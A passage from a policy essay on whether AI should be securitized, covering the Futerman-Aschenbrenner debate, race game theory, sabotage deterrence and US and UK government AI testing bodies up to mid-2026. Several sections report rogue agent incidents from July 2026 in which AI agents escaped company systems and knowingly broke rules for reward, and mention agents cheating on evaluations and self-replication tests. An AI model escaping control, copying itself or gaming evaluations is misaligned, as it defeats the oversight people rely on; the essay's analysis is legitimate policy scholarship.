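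Futerman counted 31 mentions of "national security" in Aschenbrenner's text and six of "humanity". This is weak evidence of Aschenbrenner's priorities, since a writer can care about humanity without using the word. The scenario that worries him most is stronger evidence, because the threat in it is another country rather than the AI itself. In that scenario, China or another adversary steals a model just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI.

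In the comments, Stephen Clare objected that Aschenbrenner cares about American security as a way to protect everyone's future. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know what the right values are and wants to leave room for many. Futerman answered that the motive makes little difference, because a government that puts national security first for humanity's sake will take the same measures as one that does so out of nationalism. Futerman seems right that the measures would be the same, but this does not show that they are mistaken.

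Clare's stronger objection was that governments will compete regardless of what anyone writes if being a few months behind in AI could leave a country permanently weaker. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, asked whether military and economic incentives might matter at least as much as rhetoric. Futerman accepts in his essay that material facts affect how easily an issue becomes a security matter, but he treats the security claim as decisive. He gives little evidence for this, and his argument faces the old objection that a speech can precede a decision without causing it.

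Later events have not settled the dispute. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This is what Futerman feared, but nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner's essay caused it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) finds no clear sign that China is publicly trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It cites Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race has been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. If he is right, incentives alone have not yet produced a race. China could be racing in secret, and Rendall and colleagues warn that it may start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

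Futerman also argued that AGI might cost so much that only a government could pay for it, in which case securitizing AI would bring AGI closer. This argument is less convincing now that companies have paid for enormous data centers themselves.

### National security's record and the influence of experts

Futerman's second premise, based on Sears's ten cases, was that national securitization has a poor record on dangers that threaten everyone. Clare replied that a poor record is not enough without showing that the alternative is safer, and that a failed attempt at international cooperation could let dangerous AI spread or help entrench authoritarian governments. Futerman answered that he had at least offered historical evidence, whereas Aschenbrenner had offered no case in which national securitization made the world safer. He added that a secretive national race might entrench authoritarian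 rule just as easily.

Futerman is right that the two sides had not offered equal evidence. But Sears's cases support a narrower claim than Futerman needs, because governments have sometimes accepted restraint for national security reasons, as they did with missile defenses. One commenter pointed out that Futerman had made national securitization dangerous partly by definition, and Futerman conceded that he had worded the point poorly.

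His third premise was that expert communities can influence which account of a danger wins. Scientists helped persuade governments to take the ozone hole and nuclear winter seriously, though the atomic scientists of the 1940s failed. Futerman thought AI safety researchers had better chances than most, because they had more money and already held useful positions. He named Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's predecessor), and members of the British civil service. AI companies had also said publicly that their products might endanger humanity, which would make the danger harder for them to deny than global warming had been for oil companies.

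Aschenbrenner holds much the same view of expert influence but wants to use that influence differently. He likens his circle to Szilard, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb. Futerman found these odd role models, since Szilard and Oppenheimer failed in their later efforts to make the bomb safe and Teller promoted exaggerated accounts of Soviet weapons. The comparison also weakens the case for Futerman's optimism a little, because scientists had a great deal of influence while the government needed them to build the bomb but much less when they asked it to hold back.

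One commenter drew the opposite lesson from the politics of 2024. He thought there was too much opposition to any sensible AI policy, and that Republicans might listen to national security officials when they would not listen to safety researchers. Futerman replied that pessimism about international cooperation is no reason to choose an approach with such a bad record. The commenter reasonably asked what alternative was left.

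### Whether a moratorium could hold

The fourth premise was that Aschenbrenner had not properly considered a moratorium (an agreed halt to development) or international collaboration. Futerman quoted Aschenbrenner calling a pause "clearly not the way". Clare pointed to a passage Futerman had overlooked, in which Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would be unstable because governments that feared AI would also see how much they could gain by breaking the agreement. Either side could "break out" by racing through an intelligence explosion, and each would worry that the other was about to do so.

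Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage but thought it too short to carry such an important conclusion. In his view, whether a treaty is stable depends on what states want. States that want above all to survive may prefer an agreement to a race that could end in war. He also saw an advantage over 1946, when the Americans already had the bomb. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to disarm first.

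Later in the discussion, he gave his most useful answer, which was that even if a treaty would be unstable, it does not follow that governments should securitize AI as a national matter. They could also regulate it through ordinary politics, or treat it as a risk in Corry's sense. He called the failure to see this the biggest mistake he had found in responses to his essay. The point matters for rogue agents because governments can require tests, logs and incident reports without first reaching an agreement with China. But those measures would not stop another country from racing, so they address only part of Aschenbrenner's argument.

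### Who could keep the models from being stolen

Many of Futerman's readers sided with Aschenbrenner on one point, that AI companies need better computer security. Futerman writes that stronger protection for model weights could come through ordinary politics. A government can set security standards for companies, as it does for banks, without taking them over. Aschenbrenner would answer that such standards stop ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service that has made stealing the weights its top priority.

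In the comments, Futerman went further and said he was unsure whether better security was important. He argued that if China can steal any model the United States builds, the United States has less to gain from racing, and a pause becomes more likely. He even thought sharing weights with China might do some good.

That argument leaves out rogue agents. A company that can't stop a spy from copying its model probably can't stop the model's own agents from copying it either. Poor security may discourage a race between states, but it also makes an escape more likely to last.

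However, state control would not solve the problem quickly. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built with existing components could bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into its data centers, and that moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. The original Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union despite being under military guard.

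### The Manhattan trap

Futerman's next contribution, *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), relied much less on rhetoric. Katzke and Futerman accepted two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive. They argued that these assumptions make a race too dangerous to be worth running.

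The first danger is war. If superintelligence could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack American data centers before the project finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what was coming, could not detect the project, or expected to win the race itself. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second is ruled out because the project would need data centers too large to hide. In the third, the race would be too close to leave time for safety.

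Spying creates a similar dilemma for the project. If Chinese agents can steal the model, China keeps up by using what the United States paid to develop, but if they cannot, China may see force as its only remaining way to stop the project.

A race also makes it more likely that people lose control of the technology. An AI system that could defeat every army would be the worst kind to lose control of. It would also have to improve very suddenly to give one country so large a lead, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve the democracy it was supposed to defend. This is their answer to Aschenbrenner's argument about the chain of command, since they worry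 that whoever replaces the company head he is concerned about would have the same power.

They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

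Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on that 0. A state may consider being at a rival's mercy far worse than a mutual race, and Katzke and Futerman assume that states count it as the worst outcome. If it scores −100 instead of 0, a state has to be about 93 percent sure that its rival will hold back too before holding back makes sense. They could reply that a mutual race might end in war or extinction and should also score very low. With −90 for a mutual race, the required confidence falls to about 56 percent. Their model shows that a stable agreement is possible, but not how much trust it would need,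 because that depends on how badly each government rates outcomes that nobody has experienced.

They argue that satellites could spot the data centers that a superintelligence project would need, so a government could check on a rival without seeing its other secrets. They concede that this would be harder if training became more efficient or were spread across many sites. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, an agreement of this kind would only buy time. It would also give intelligence agencies a large role, since they operate the satellites.

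*The Manhattan Trap* answers Clare better than Futerman did in 2024, because it accepts that incentives matter and argues that they favor restraint. It also departs from Sears, since governments would only need to see that a race threatens their own survival, not put humanity first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue similarly that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

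### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, also rejects a Manhattan Project for AI but still frames AI as a security issue. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with defense contracts, at the time. They warn that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, which they call "global Russian roulette" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote.

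Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their solution on the reaction that Katzke and Futerman fear. They expect that if one country makes a bid for superintelligence, its rivals will try to stop it, first with cyberattacks on its training runs and, as a last resort, with attacks on its data centers. They think this threat could deter every country from trying, and call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to make more chips at home.

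Critics such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have argued that mutual sabotage probably would not work. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in at least one way. Everyone can tell when a nuclear missile has landed, but a government might not know how close its rival is to superintelligence, or whether a cyberattack has set it back by a week or a year. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless activity in a data center. They think war would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way, but by then it might be too late.

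Deterrence by sabotage would also give intelligence agencies and armed forces the permanent job of watching foreign AI projects and preparing to disable them. Its aim is restraint, but it gives authority to the same bodies as Aschenbrenner's plan. Rogue agents would make the arrangement more dangerous, because if each side expects the other to attack its data centers with software, an escaped agent found in a rival's data center will look like that attack. The developer's government will then have to convince the rival that nobody sent it.

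### How defense interests use the language of safety

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have changed the meaning of safety, and that this change has helped bring unreliable systems into military use. They call this "safety revisionism".

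Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed ways to calculate how much risk a technology adds to people's lives. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target at least a thousand times lower. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies now do both.

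One of their examples is the safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers normally check it against a risk threshold set beforehand. At the strictest of four standard levels, for instance, a protective system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have applied the term to claims, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what probability of failure is acceptable or what counts as a catastrophe. A military buyer who sees the term may assume that the system has been checked against a preset risk threshold.

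The Defense Department set up Task Force Lima to decide how to evaluate large AI models for military use. According to Khlaaf and West, it tested general capabilities instead of applying established military safety methods, and it ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. They blame talk of an arms race with China and talk of extinction. In their view, each makes speed seem so important that officials accept risks they would reject in a power plant or an aircraft.

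Their criticism of the terminology is persuasive, and it reveals a routine way for security agencies to gain influence: adopting a safety institute's vocabulary and tests, then using them for their own purposes. The Paris School studies this kind of process, but Futerman's essay mostly misses it. Their account of who is to blame is weaker, because it groups researchers who oppose an arms race with companies that profit from one. They also treat the danger of AI systems acting on their own as speculative, which was arguable in early 2025 but has become outdated since the disclosure of rogue agent incidents from July 2026 onward. Those incidents do support their demand for tests tied to particular uses, since an agent's behavior can depend heavily on its permissions and network access.

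### Whether warnings of extinction serve industry

Other critics go further and say that warnings of extinction benefit the companies. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped found Google's AI research group, accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to bring in rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Responding that year to an open letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued instead that imagined future minds were distracting people from the harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers.

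The companies' behavior only partly fits Ng's suspicion. Some company heads signed a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Rendall and colleagues point out that many of the experts who signed were independent of industry, and a company gains little from a demand to stop building its main product. Sincere warnings could still help large companies if the resulting rules were expensive to follow but changed nothing else.

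There is stronger evidence that industry benefits from talk of a race than from talk of extinction. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying about competition with China comes from technology companies. They quote Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote in August 2026 in favor of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A company can use the race to argue against regulation and for government contracts, whereas the fear of extinction supports limits on its own work. Khlaaf and West treat the two kinds of talk as reinforcing each other. Sometimes they do, as when Aschenbrenner presents an American lead as the way to make AI safe, but they can also support opposing policies.

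Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the warnings have been too mild. He and Nate Soares put their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Advocates of speaking plainly argue that officials can't act on a danger that experts only hint at, and that softening the message to seem respectable leaves the public thinking the problem is minor. Speaking plainly also suits humanity macrosecuritization, which needs an audience in many countries and can't easily reach one through private briefings.

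Appeals to protect humanity as a whole can also lead to calls for military force. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike to enforce a worldwide halt. He wanted to protect everyone, but his proposal is as extreme as anything in Aschenbrenner's essay. Katzke and Futerman disagree with him about enforcement. They think that governments that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat, and that the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter the others.

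### After the incidents of July 2026

Futerman had allowed that public alarm might favor cooperation in one situation, if people saw the AI itself as the threat rather than a rival who might get it first. He expected them to then be more open to protecting humanity as a whole. The incidents disclosed from July 2026 tested this expectation because the agents had acted without anyone's orders.

The clearest response from this side came in October, when Rendall and colleagues cited the investigations of the incidents at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They argued against racing on this ground and on the older grounds that a rival might win or the competition might lead to war. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with China, since joint research might succeed even if a treaty does not. Whoever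 built superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it.

The incidents strengthened their case but did not change their conclusion. In 2025, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung had already argued against racing to AGI, and Matthew Rendall had written on failed macrosecuritization before July. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, discussed the incidents' larger meaning in an August interview titled "The A.I.s are already out of control". Rendall and colleagues cite that interview for her view that spying could wipe out any lead a country gained, an argument against racing that was also familiar before July.

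A committed supporter of a government project could read the same events differently. Aschenbrenner had listed autonomous hacking among the shocks that would bring in the national security state, and an escape from a private company's systems supports his complaint that such companies are not up to the job. Each side can therefore point to something it predicted, but the incidents are better evidence that AI is difficult to control than of who should control it. President Donald Trump was still describing AI as a race in September, when he said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

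### Disagreements about facts and about values

Clare thought the main disagreements were about facts. Many of them are, so more evidence could narrow the dispute, though it wouldn't bring certainty. Intelligence agencies and outside researchers can look for signs that China is racing. Engineers can test how well satellites, inspectors and chips that report their own use would reveal a forbidden project. Security specialists can measure how often hired hackers manage to steal a company's model weights.

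Other factual questions are harder to answer in time. Aschenbrenner thinks a few extra months might be enough to bring superintelligence under control. Anyone who thinks it would take decades will see no use in a lead of a year, and will find a moratorium attractive even if it might fail. This disagreement over how long control would take may divide the two sides more than their views about national security do. Studying today's agents can't settle it, because superintelligence might fail in new ways.

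The first disagreement about values concerns whether extinction would be worse than domination by an authoritarian rival. Some people would rather risk extinction than let such a rival dominate the world, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the first atomic test, saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending humanity. In one example, Katzke and Futerman suppose that the United States considers extinction and Chinese dominance equally bad. It would then build a superintelligence if it saw a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that China would build one otherwise. Given the same probabilities, a government that thought extinction ten times worse than Chinese dominance would not build it.

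Futerman also values American leadership less than Aschenbrenner does. He thinks the United States would probably use great power better than its authoritarian rivals, but he doubts that its security agencies have a good record of protecting pluralism. He also wants the future to go well for animals and other sentient beings. Khlaaf and West raise the separate question of who may decide how much risk is acceptable. They would object to a small group of experts deciding this even if the group's figures were correct. Aschenbrenner, who wants decisions made at wartime speed, gives much less weight to who makes them.

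### The five questions

Aschenbrenner's case for a government project and the case for protecting humanity as a whole are competing securitizing moves, and neither had persuaded the governments whose support was needed.

| Question | National securitization | Humanity macrosecuritization |
|---|---|---|
| Who called it a threat? | Aschenbrenner, and later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Signers of the 2023 extinction statement, Yudkowsky and Soares, with Futerman arguing for this approach |
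| What did the speaker say needed protection? | The United States and other democracies, above all from China | Humanity |
| Who accepted the claim? | The commission, which can only advise Congress | Many researchers and some company heads, but no group of governments able to impose a halt |
| What extraordinary measures followed? | None that anyone has traced to the essay | None |
| Which body gained authority? | None as a direct result | None |

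## Government AI testing moves toward security agencies, 2023 to June 2026

While researchers argued about a large government AI project, governments were deciding which public bodies would examine new AI models and what they would look for. Britain and the United States gave the job to civilian institutes in 2023. By June 2026, both institutes had dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the director of the NSA had gained the power to decide which models would qualify for a new federal review. These changes determined which bodies already had staff, contacts and authority when the first rogue agent incidents became public in July.

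### Civilian institutes and classified tests

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute within its science and technology department in November 2023. The United States announced its own the same month and put it in NIST, the standards agency that had competed with the NSA over computer security in the 1980s. Neither institute could force a company to hand over a model.

President Joe Biden divided American AI testing among government agencies in a national security memorandum of October 2024. He made the institute the main contact for private AI developers and told it to set up voluntary, unclassified testing of models before release, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He told the NSA's AI Security Center, created in 2023, to develop classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks, and gave the Energy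 Department the equivalent task for nuclear and radiological dangers.

Security agencies were therefore involved almost from the start. The civilians managed relations with the companies, and the security agencies ran the secret tests. The TRAINS Taskforce, a joint group that the institute convened from November 2024, connected the two.

### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of defense and foreign policy officials. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the risks the institute would focus on. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home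 Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle described the renaming both as a renewed focus and as no change in priorities. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* calls the change a significant departure from the 2023 mandate, which had ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. Kyle and eWeek are each partly right. The institute's scientists had concentrated on dangerous capabilities from early on, so their daily work changed little. But the 2023 mandate had also allowed them to study social harms, and Kyle moved that subject to other programs in his department.

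The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and intelligence uses of AI. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) described the partnership more narrowly, as joint work to assess what advanced models could do in sciences with both civilian and military uses. Assessing a model is different from deploying it, so the partnership is weak evidence that the UK institute was becoming part of the military. It is better evidence that civilian and defense experts were forming a field of the kind Bigo describes.

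As far as rogue agents are concerned, the change in Britain was mostly one of name. The institute stayed in a civilian department and gained no new legal powers, and Kyle announced one new team and no cuts. In his letter, Kyle cited a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The institute also kept studying AI that escapes control. In April 2025 its researchers published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself onto other machines, and in July it launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

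### The US institute becomes CAISI

The American change went further. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This resembles Wæver's suspicion that officials use the security label to gain control of an issue. But Lutnick also promised that commercial AI would stay "secure to our national security standards", so he objected to regulation, not to treating AI as a security matter.

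CAISI remained part of NIST and kept the institute's main work. It would still be industry's first point of contact, sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes a statement that describes this as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. Lutnick also told CAISI to assess rival countries' AI and international competition, and to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Only seven months earlier, the institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes.

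Lutnick's instructions to CAISI did not mention American AI systems that might act on their own. He told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and to look for hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' AI systems. The list fits Deudney's fear that security talk distracts a country from its own part in a problem. CAISI still did some work on systems acting on their own, and its researchers later wrote about AI agents that cheat on evaluations.

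By November 2026, CAISI had become NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the clearest case of a change in name only. Its list of tasks was almost the same, except that "SI" had replaced "AI".

CAISI meanwhile became more useful to the security agencies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 5, 2026) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that its staff could test for capabilities that safeguards might hide. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

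MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI, a civilian body, then had agreements with five leading developers and was the government's main way to see unreleased models. Intelligence agencies could take part, but CAISI had made the arrangements.

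### Claude Mythos and the withdrawn draft

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. The company withheld it from the public and gave selected organizations access first, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

Officials worried about what would happen when other models reached the same level. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a House Republican Policy Committee summary for members of Congress, describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input. A criminal or a foreign government could do great harm with such a model even if it followed instructions and never escaped human control.

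President Donald Trump was due to sign an AI executive order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed the event after inviting the heads of leading AI companies, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The withdrawn draft provided for a government review of up to 90 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut this to 30 but was otherwise nearly identical, according to Lennett. The press had already reported the NSA's part in the plan in May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The delay therefore seems to have shortened the companies' wait without changing who would review their models.

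### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump created a category called the "covered frontier model", based on a model's advanced cyber capabilities. He gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for those capabilities and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

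| Body | Role under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Its director decides what counts as a covered frontier model. It also develops the benchmarks and the framework with the Treasury and CISA |
| Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and get them repaired. It also works on the benchmarks and the framework |
| CISA | Issues binding directives to protect civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. It also works on the benchmarks and the framework |
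| National Cyber Director | Advises on the clearinghouse, the benchmarks and the framework, among other tasks, but leads none of them |
| NIST | Advises on the benchmarks and the framework |
| CAISI | None, since the order does not name it |

Reports of the order overstated NIST's role. Washington Technology listed it among the agencies that would establish the classified evaluation process, but Trump only required the three lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. IAPS, a policy institute, correctly names the lead agencies as the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. Before deciding what counts as a covered model, the NSA director must consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but nobody from Commerce. The NSA could still involve CAISI, since the agencies may coordinate with others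 "as appropriate", but it did not have to.

Trump gave no reason for choosing the Treasury to run the clearinghouse. Banks are attractive targets and already deal with the department, which may be relevant. The choice shows that a government worried about national security does not necessarily give all the work to a security agency.

Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days come before the company shares the model with those partners, which may happen well before the public can use it. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes them less exactly as a period before release. Anthropic chose the early users of Mythos,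 but under the framework the government would have a say in who could start repairing their systems first.

All of this is voluntary. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. The NSA director can declare a model covered but cannot use the order to delay its release. Congress could still require licenses by law. The clause also does not address informal pressure, and a company that wants government contracts may find a voluntary request hard to refuse.

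Trump's order calls for tests of hacking skill, but the risk from rogue agents also depends on whether a model follows its instructions. The order would cover a highly capable model that reliably follows its instructions but miss a weaker one that often ignores them. It would also miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. CAISI's task list is wider, but the order does not use CAISI's other findings to decide which models are covered.

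The benchmarks are secret. The three agencies may share results with developers and researchers as they see fit, but outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. CAISI may still publish its own evaluations, and it has since published one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that came out two weeks after the order. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that NIST and CAISI are civilian bodies that work in public, but its complaint that their work "is now being censored" is stronger than the text of the order supports. There is also good reason to keep some of the tests secret, since a detailed list of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold.

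That reason does not apply to the rules for how companies and the government cooperate. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that the framework was ready, but in September its *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released it.

### The memorandum of June 5

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for defense and intelligence. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the memorandum aims to speed up adoption and better protect AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation. The White House published it as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its addressees include the secretaries of war, energy and the treasury and the heads of the intelligence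 agencies, but not the secretary of commerce.

Trump's memorandum gave the NSA several jobs. Its AI Security Center, with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence, would form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced technology. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, run joint exercises and improve data center security. Aschenbrenner had asked for much of this in 2024, but he thought it would take a government project. Trump offered it to private companies as a service. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI in national security work, at whatever classification level they thought suitable. A classified annex was due within 90 days.

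Trump also rescinded Biden's 2024 memorandum, which had made the civilian institute industry's main contact and instructed it to test models before release. CAISI kept both roles, but they now rested on directions from the commerce secretary and on the administration's AI Action Plan. A later secretary could withdraw those directions without the president's signature.

Trump told the agencies to make sure that no company could disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off its tools during a war. But when rogue agents run on the developer's servers, the quickest way to stop them is for the developer to cut them off. If a military system went rogue, the developer would need official permission to cut it off, unless the contract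 made an exception for emergencies.

The memorandum does contain some safety requirements. The systems that agencies adopt must be "steerable, and controllable", and agencies must prioritize research on these qualities. It also defines "AI incident response", which covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data, although the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The definition is a poor fit for an agent that functions properly but does something nobody asked it to do.

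Most critics had other concerns, about what the government might do with AI that obeys it. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that Trump revoked some of Biden's restrictions.

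A week later, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), Trump replaced the 1990 directive that had ended the NSA's responsibility for sensitive unclassified information. He did not restore that responsibility. The memorandum applies only to national security systems, and NIST's standards remain the normal minimum even for those.

### What official language shows

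If AI had become securitized before June 2026, official documents should show signs of it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for such signs in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts, CNN and the *New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", counted how often each code occurred and noted which occurred together. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared in a journal of the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia.

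A study of 25 texts distinguishes two kinds of security language. Threat-based language names an opponent, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy, while risk-based language follows the logic of Corry's riskification. Two of the texts used neither and treated AI as an ordinary political issue.

The contrast is clearest between Biden's executive order of October 2023 and a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. "Regulation" made up 20.3 percent of the codes in the order and 3.3 percent in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.6 percent in the order and 10.7 percent in the report. The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Most of the technical experts spoke of a danger to humanity, but Aschenbrenner was an exception.

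Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the kind of institution largely explains the language. They also considered the party in power but found the evidence inconclusive, because some of Trump's first-term orders were also written in terms of risk. Their explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the commission's assignment, since a body Congress creates to study national security will naturally write about rivals and weapons. The codes also do not separate descriptions of military AI from calls for it. In a background paper by the Congressional Research Service, 43.7 percent of the codes were "militarization", though such papers are meant to inform legislators, not to demand emergency powers.

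Their most useful argument is that the effect of securitization depends less on whether a speaker wants to protect the nation or humanity than on which danger the speaker describes and what measures follow. A government that fears biological weapons out of concern for its own country may make developers add safeguards that protect everyone. If it mainly fears losing a race, its measures will probably make cooperation harder. This is a better guide than Futerman's contrast between nation and humanity. By this standard, the June documents are mixed. Repairing software flaws helps people in every country that uses the software, but the promise of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" in the June 5 memorandum suggests a race.

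Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through each text and linked terms that appeared in it together. They then measured which terms had the most links and which ones stood closest to "safety". For closeness they used normalized pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms share a window with how often they would do so by chance:

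NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both *x* and *y*. The score is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always do.

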